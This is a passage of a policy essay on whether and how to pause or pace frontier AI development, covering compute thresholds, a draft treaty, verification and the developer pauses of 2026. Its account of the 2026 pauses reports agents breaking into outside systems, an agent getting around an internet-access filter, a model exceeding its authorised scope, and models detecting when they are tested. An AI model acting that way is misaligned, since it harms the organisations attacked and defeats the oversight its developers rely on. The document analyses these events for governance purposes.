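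The sixteenfold figure is the least certain. It comes from a blog post by Aaron Scher, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, but an average weighted by Scher's own judgement gave 60, and he warned that the analysis might contain major mistakes. Some of the recent fall probably comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which have to be built first. If so, a halt at the frontier would slow the fall as well.

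These are averages, and progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Lawmakers could not have scheduled a revision of the law to coincide with that jump.

As the compute needed falls, inspectors would also have to watch smaller sites. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, keeping the same protection would mean lowering that limit to less than one chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. They would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training.

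The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants regulators to replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably drop. Capability is what matters, but nobody can reliably predict it before a model is trained, so a capability threshold works better for controlling releases than for stopping a training run in advance.

Even as algorithms improve, the leading systems will come from the largest and most visible sites as long as more compute produces a more capable model. Better algorithms are therefore a bigger problem for a government that wants to keep a known dangerous capability from spreading widely than for one that wants to stop the first superintelligence.

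### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average. Its late 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year. The gap can also widen. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's capability index, where the best closed model scored 58.

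Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Many are openly available, and the draft treaty would let people keep using them, forbidding only further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Open release is the clearest case of a chance to regulate that disappears with time, because a government cannot delete every copy of a file. If a future open model can help someone make a weapon, a law passed after its release will not remove the copies people already have.

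If somebody tests closed models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results, the lag also gives governments and companies a few months or more to prepare for open models with the same capabilities.

### Investment, revenue and users

AI shows some signs of a mature technology more than others, and the most advanced is investment. Tom's Hardware, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, much of it for AI. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The investors who bought those shares now have a financial reason to dislike a halt.

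Revenue has grown almost as fast. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year.

Business use is more modest. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Most firms could still manage without AI, though fewer will be able to each year.

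The industry is also spending on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The makers of leaded petrol never divided like this over stricter regulation, and the split among AI companies gives legislators some room to act.

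Entrenchment is a bigger obstacle to Heinberg's ban than to a stop on training new models. The draft treaty would let data centres keep running existing models for paying customers, so their owners would not lose everything. But investors have paid for expected growth, much of which depends on better models, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would impose costs on financial markets.

### AI that speeds up AI research

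If AI systems help to build their successors, all of these trends could accelerate. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers worked at the company for eleven weeks, studied data on unreleased models and interviewed staff about 15 times. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark index behind this estimate grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

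METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. People still direct the work, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

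Employees' own estimates are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company could still be moving only about twice as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast.

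Other measures have the same problem. Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

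There are several reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress:

- According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Different ways of analysing Anthropic's own models gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later one look faster.
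- The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and may exaggerate gains in other work.
- Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential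 RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this extrapolates far from one year of data at one company.

Even a moderate acceleration would still matter for compute limits. If AI doubled the speed at which algorithms improve, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the 3.6 years in the earlier table would become 1.8.

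Companies may also be slow to notice when they have crossed a threshold they set for themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and says the public report understated the acceleration. If a law used this kind of threshold as a trigger, someone outside the company would need to decide when it had been reached.

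### What makes control easier

As happened with CFCs, some changes are making AI easier to control even as its use grows. In 2023 no outside group had spent months inside a leading developer with access to its unreleased models. METR has now done so, and its staff know more about what to measure than any regulator did three years ago. The agent break-ins of July 2026 gave legislators a concrete example of lost control, and some have since proposed to ban superintelligence. Political support for controlling AI is probably easier to get now, although the technical problem has become harder.

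Engineers might also build controls into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They had seen no significant progress a year later, but they think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. AI chips usually last only a few years, so new rules for factories would soon cover most of the world's supply. Old unmonitored chips would still be a danger, since a secret project needs only enough for one training run.

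Some people would support a pause, but only later, when more capable models could help with safety research and voters could see the danger more clearly. A needless pause now might also discredit a later one. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which requires far more intrusive inspection. A pause also takes time to arrange, and governments that had already carried out a short one would have inspectors and procedures ready for a longer one.

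On balance, the case for acting early is stronger for measures that take years to build, such as a register of chips, than for stopping training on any particular date. A register would be useful even if the danger turned out to be distant, and governments would lose little by abandoning it.

### Rivals who would carry on

The most common objection to a halt is that rivals, especially China, would keep going. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

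Supporters of a treaty mostly agree with him about the numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without stopping anyone else, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be worldwide. The objection therefore rules out a long halt by one country, but not a treaty or a brief pause by a country that is ahead.

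It is also unclear whether China would sign. The Baruch Plan failed partly because it favoured the country that was ahead, and the draft treaty tries to avoid this. The United States and China would be the first two members of its governing council, each with a veto, and the proposal acknowledges that America would give up its lead. But a fair offer may not be enough if a government wants the technology more than an agreement, as Stalin's did. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree, and that political will would follow once leaders understood the risk. The nuclear case gives this hope limited support.

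### What enforcement would require

Another objection is that nobody could verify such a treaty. The draft shows how much verification its supporters think they would need.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developers submit code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
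| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and below what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for a model it released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues set the limit there partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. The allowance of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, follows from these limits. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

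Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every country would have to find all its larger groups of chips, put them in declared sites and register them. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would watch the sites continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A country outside the treaty would find it hard to buy chips. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways.

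The plan is convincing for the largest data centres and much less so for small ones. It says it is unclear whether anyone could find even a hidden site with 1,000 chips, about 60 times the allowance. The plan would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. These methods work well when a government is looking for a private company's chips, but a government hiding its own chips controls most of the records and can threaten the witnesses. Short-notice inspections would help only if other countries knew where to look.

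Research would be even harder to police, since a new algorithm takes up no space and uses no power. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They propose that officials interview these people and protect those who report violations. They concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

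No arms treaty has been certain to detect all cheating, so it is more useful to ask whether an AI treaty would miss enough cheating to be dangerous. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could not train today's largest models in any reasonable time, so a treaty signed now would be fairly robust. That margin shrinks each year as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. The difficulty of verification is therefore a better argument for acting soon than any of the other objections, though people usually raise it as a reason not to act at all.

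### Chips that pile up

Critics also warn that a pause could make later progress more sudden. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms, so the first training run after the pause would be much larger than the last one before it. Frontier training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a company that resumed after three years could start a training run 64 to 125 times as large without anyone having seen models of the sizes in between.

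Such a jump would bring AI roughly to where it would have been without the pause, and probably no further. But society would miss the chance to learn from the small failures of the intermediate models, which is a serious loss for anyone who expects rules to follow experience, as in aviation. A company could reduce this loss by resuming in steps, but competition would push the company to skip them.

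The draft treaty addresses this problem by letting its council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that new chips mostly replace old ones. With the treaty's restrictions on research, much less would accumulate during a halt. A pause that covered only training, like the one proposed in the 2023 open letter, would lack this protection, though little would accumulate in six months. The critics' point is therefore a good reason to include chips in any long halt.

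Under the draft, a country that left the treaty could still start a large training run quickly with the chips it already had. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might give other countries a decade to respond, but it would also end today's AI services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, but acknowledge that they may have struck the wrong balance.

### The cost of delay

The last main objection is that a halt would reduce growth and, if advanced AI would find cures sooner, people would die who could have lived. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that a halt could leave today's chatbots in place. Yudkowsky and Soares would also permit AI for medical research as long as it had oversight and stayed well short of general intelligence. They add that a society worried about stagnation could speed up other things, for instance by letting people build more nuclear power plants.

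This reply addresses part of the loss. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold have been useful in biology, but general models may be better at the slower work of planning trials and reading the literature. Nobody knows how much of the benefit depends on general models. The reply is also weaker on economic growth, because a list of permitted uses would exclude products nobody has thought of yet.

Whether a halt would save lives on balance depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much the halt would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million avoidable deaths, about 0.75 percent of the population. The halt would still be expected to save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction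 by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 1 percent of deaths, a reduction of 0.01 points would be more than enough. This rough calculation includes only people alive today and gives every life equal weight, however many years remain.

Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay even on the most generous estimate of AI's benefits, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible should reject it. Even if the risk is high, a halt is justified only if it reduces that risk. If developers learned nothing during the halt, or a less careful country used it to take the lead, the delay would cause deaths and leave the danger just as great.

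## The pauses AI developers made in 2026

No government has imposed a halt on AI development, so the only pauses so far are those developers chose themselves. Most of the known pauses date from the second half of 2026.

### After the 2023 letter

No major developer announced a pause in the six months after the open letter of March 2023. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its planned rival to GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but the letter did not cover them because neither was more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

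In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He did not commit to the six-month pause that an open letter had called for the previous month, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Outsiders cannot distinguish a pause from a gap between two large training runs, and the same problem arose in 2026.

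In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained why they would not try to stop the development of superintelligence. They argued that its benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it fell each year and the number of developers was growing fast, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Someone who wanted to stop superintelligence could cite the falling cost and the growing number of developers as reasons to act quickly.

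Anthropic came closest to making a lasting promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise with that condition would seldom bind anyone. Anthropic made the pledge when dangerous models seemed some way off and withdrew it as they came closer, as we would expect from the weak version of the maturity argument.

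### What stopped in 2026

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In OpenAI's case, the largest, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

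OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work over these months, including pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. The table relies mainly on the companies' statements and press reports of them.

| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could check |
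|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Sales of existing products | Two weeks, though the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed break-ins during its own tests | Cybersecurity tests by outside firms and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Other training, and sales | Several weeks | Anthropic |
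| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape past the internet filter | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work with less capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, from late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No date given | Anyone, since a release is public |
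| Anthropic, November | No incident, but a stricter standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, and sales | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and any evaluators with enough access |

The Associated Press gave a different trigger for OpenAI's September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

These pauses suggest that developers can still stop their own training when they decide to. In that sense they have not yet lost the control of AI that Heinberg feared they would lose. Their record of knowing when to stop is worse, and being able to stop is much less useful if they learn of an emergency a week late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Google's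 model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

The pauses provide less evidence about entrenchment, because no AI company withdrew a product that customers already depended on, whereas the makers of leaded petrol stopped selling theirs in 1925. The AI companies still accepted some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

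The companies also became more willing to pause as the technology matured, even though Anthropic had weakened its formal promise. They paused in 2026 because they had seen their models misbehave, whereas in 2023 they had only an open letter calling for a pause. Better information can therefore offset some of the difficulty of restraining a mature technology, at least when a pause lasts only weeks and doesn't affect sales.

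### The employees' letter and Amodei's September essay

The companies' staff had asked for a way to slow down before their executives did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a later report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the signers said that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the US government should build the ability to pace this research through international coordination. An unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous.

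The employees asked only for the option to slow down. People could support this whether or not they thought it was time to slow down, and the same is true of a register of chips.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for pacing across the industry. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He had hoped that careful companies could start a "race to the top", in which firms compete on safety. He now thought this was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

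He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators. Democratic governments and the industry would then regulate the pace together. Finally, the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The blogger thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect trade secrets.

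### A limit based on prediction

To slow down together, companies need a shared measure of how far they have gone. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p<sub>N</sub>, then

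log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

perplexity = e<sup>log-perplexity</sup>

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. The middle column below converts these levels, assuming natural logarithms.

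| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities, which nobody can yet name |

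Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. He expected current auditing methods to become less effective, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. He also thought AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

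Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws because it also reflects improvements from better algorithms. Developers can also forecast it. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could therefore apply a perplexity limit before a large run began, which is hard to do with a limit on capabilities.

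The measure also misses much of the improvement in reasoning models, which became far more capable without predicting text much better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that increase. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would use other measurements too.

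Companies also test their models on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test data and tokens. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would need a common test that developers could not see in advance, since a model trained on the test would get a misleadingly good score.

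*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the proposal. On 30 November, he and Brockman set out two principles. The first is that people should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The second is that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it.

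Neither proposal specifies where the first limit should be. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki did not name the milestone or say who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman give governments no particular role and do not say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

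### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published a second essay a few hours before OpenAI's, and it gives the decisions to law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for regulating frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

1. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
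2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
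5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow 26. These limits would slow developers little today, since a new frontier model takes months to build and a developer can use the previous one in the meantime. They would matter if AI reduced the building time to weeks.

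The rule would limit how often a developer can take such a step but not how large each step can be. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so regulators would have to add them up.

The second and fifth principles would give officials the power to stop a training run, which goes further than Anthropic's plan in June. Anthropic had been asking for less in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer who uses the company's products, describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have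 overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, but legislators would be wise to ask which position it will lobby for.

Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states could build AI first. WPXI quotes two others, that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The last two reasons would apply even if rivals also paused, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that everyone joined. His answer would show whether he disagrees with the campaigners about whether a pause is politically possible or about how dangerous AI is.

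### Doubts about Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and said it might wait longer. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei, the company's CEO, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

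Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the pause. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

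The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that there was some delay. The statement doesn't show how long the delay will last or whether the company used the time well. According to thezvi, Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe" its own development or release schedule.

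Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. The complaint is a fair reply to anyone who took the essays to mean that Anthropic had slowed down generally. It is weaker as a criticism of the delay itself, because a company that postpones pretraining in November will have less to sell months later rather than immediately. Even the 2023 letter would have let companies keep selling existing models. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

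The 14-day rule is harder to trust than the delay because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei does not say that anyone outside the company checks these decisions. Evaluators with access to the company's computing records could check them. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution", and he calls Anthropic's measures experiments.

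### The charge that the rules favour incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials who could switch AI off. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that served its own interests. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about AI's dangers.

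A company can sincerely support a rule and still benefit from it. Samuel Insull wanted state regulation of electricity partly because it protected his monopoly. Amodei's law would exempt companies far from the frontier, but a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same tests and evaluators as Anthropic with much less money. But if the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, it would slow the leader and give other companies time to catch up.

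In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the same conflict of interest is a reason for more regulation. He writes that Anthropic is winning the race, so neither it nor its rivals should set the pace. His objection applies more to OpenAI's plan for an agreement between companies than to Amodei's proposal, in his second essay, to give an agency the final decision. The agency would still need the companies' help to understand the models, as the FAA needed Boeing's.

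### Campaigners who find pacing too weak

Other critics think Anthropic should not be building these models at all. Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company in San Francisco. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that a company that warns of the danger but keeps building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

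Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, defends Anthropic with a hypothetical calculation. If things go well 80 percent of the time when Anthropic leads and 60 percent when a less careful company does, Anthropic would double the risk of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 percent, by stopping alone.

That result assumes that nobody would follow Anthropic's example. Suppose instead that its rivals would also stop with probability p, and that a joint stop would reduce the risk to 5 percent. Stopping would then be the safer choice if

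0.05p + 0.40(1 − p) < 0.20

which is true when p is above about 57 percent. Few people would put the chance that high today. But the calculation also takes for granted that Anthropic is the safer leader, and thezvi argues that by racing, it makes the others race harder. If so, part of the 40 percent risk is Anthropic's own doing, and the case for continuing is weaker than Dearnaley's figures suggest.

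### Google, Trump and Beijing

Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. But Freedom Bunker, which mostly republishes other people's articles, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A company can consistently support a joint slowdown and carry on until one exists, because if it stopped early it would fall behind its competitors. That risk is why Altman and Brockman want shared standards. Without them, voluntary pauses will probably stay short.

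Trump rejected the September proposal and, according to Alberto, said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Congress may be more receptive. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Democratic victories in November and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely, though Trump could still veto it.

Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of AI governance. Alberto's newsletter is weak evidence of what Xi himself said, but the complaint is easy to understand. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while supporting three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Amodei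 could answer that American companies can risk slowing down only while they are ahead, and that export controls keep them ahead. That argument may persuade Congress, but it gives China little reason to slow down too.

As a smaller first step, IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid progress in AI and prepare ways to verify an agreement. They could begin this work before either agrees to slow down.
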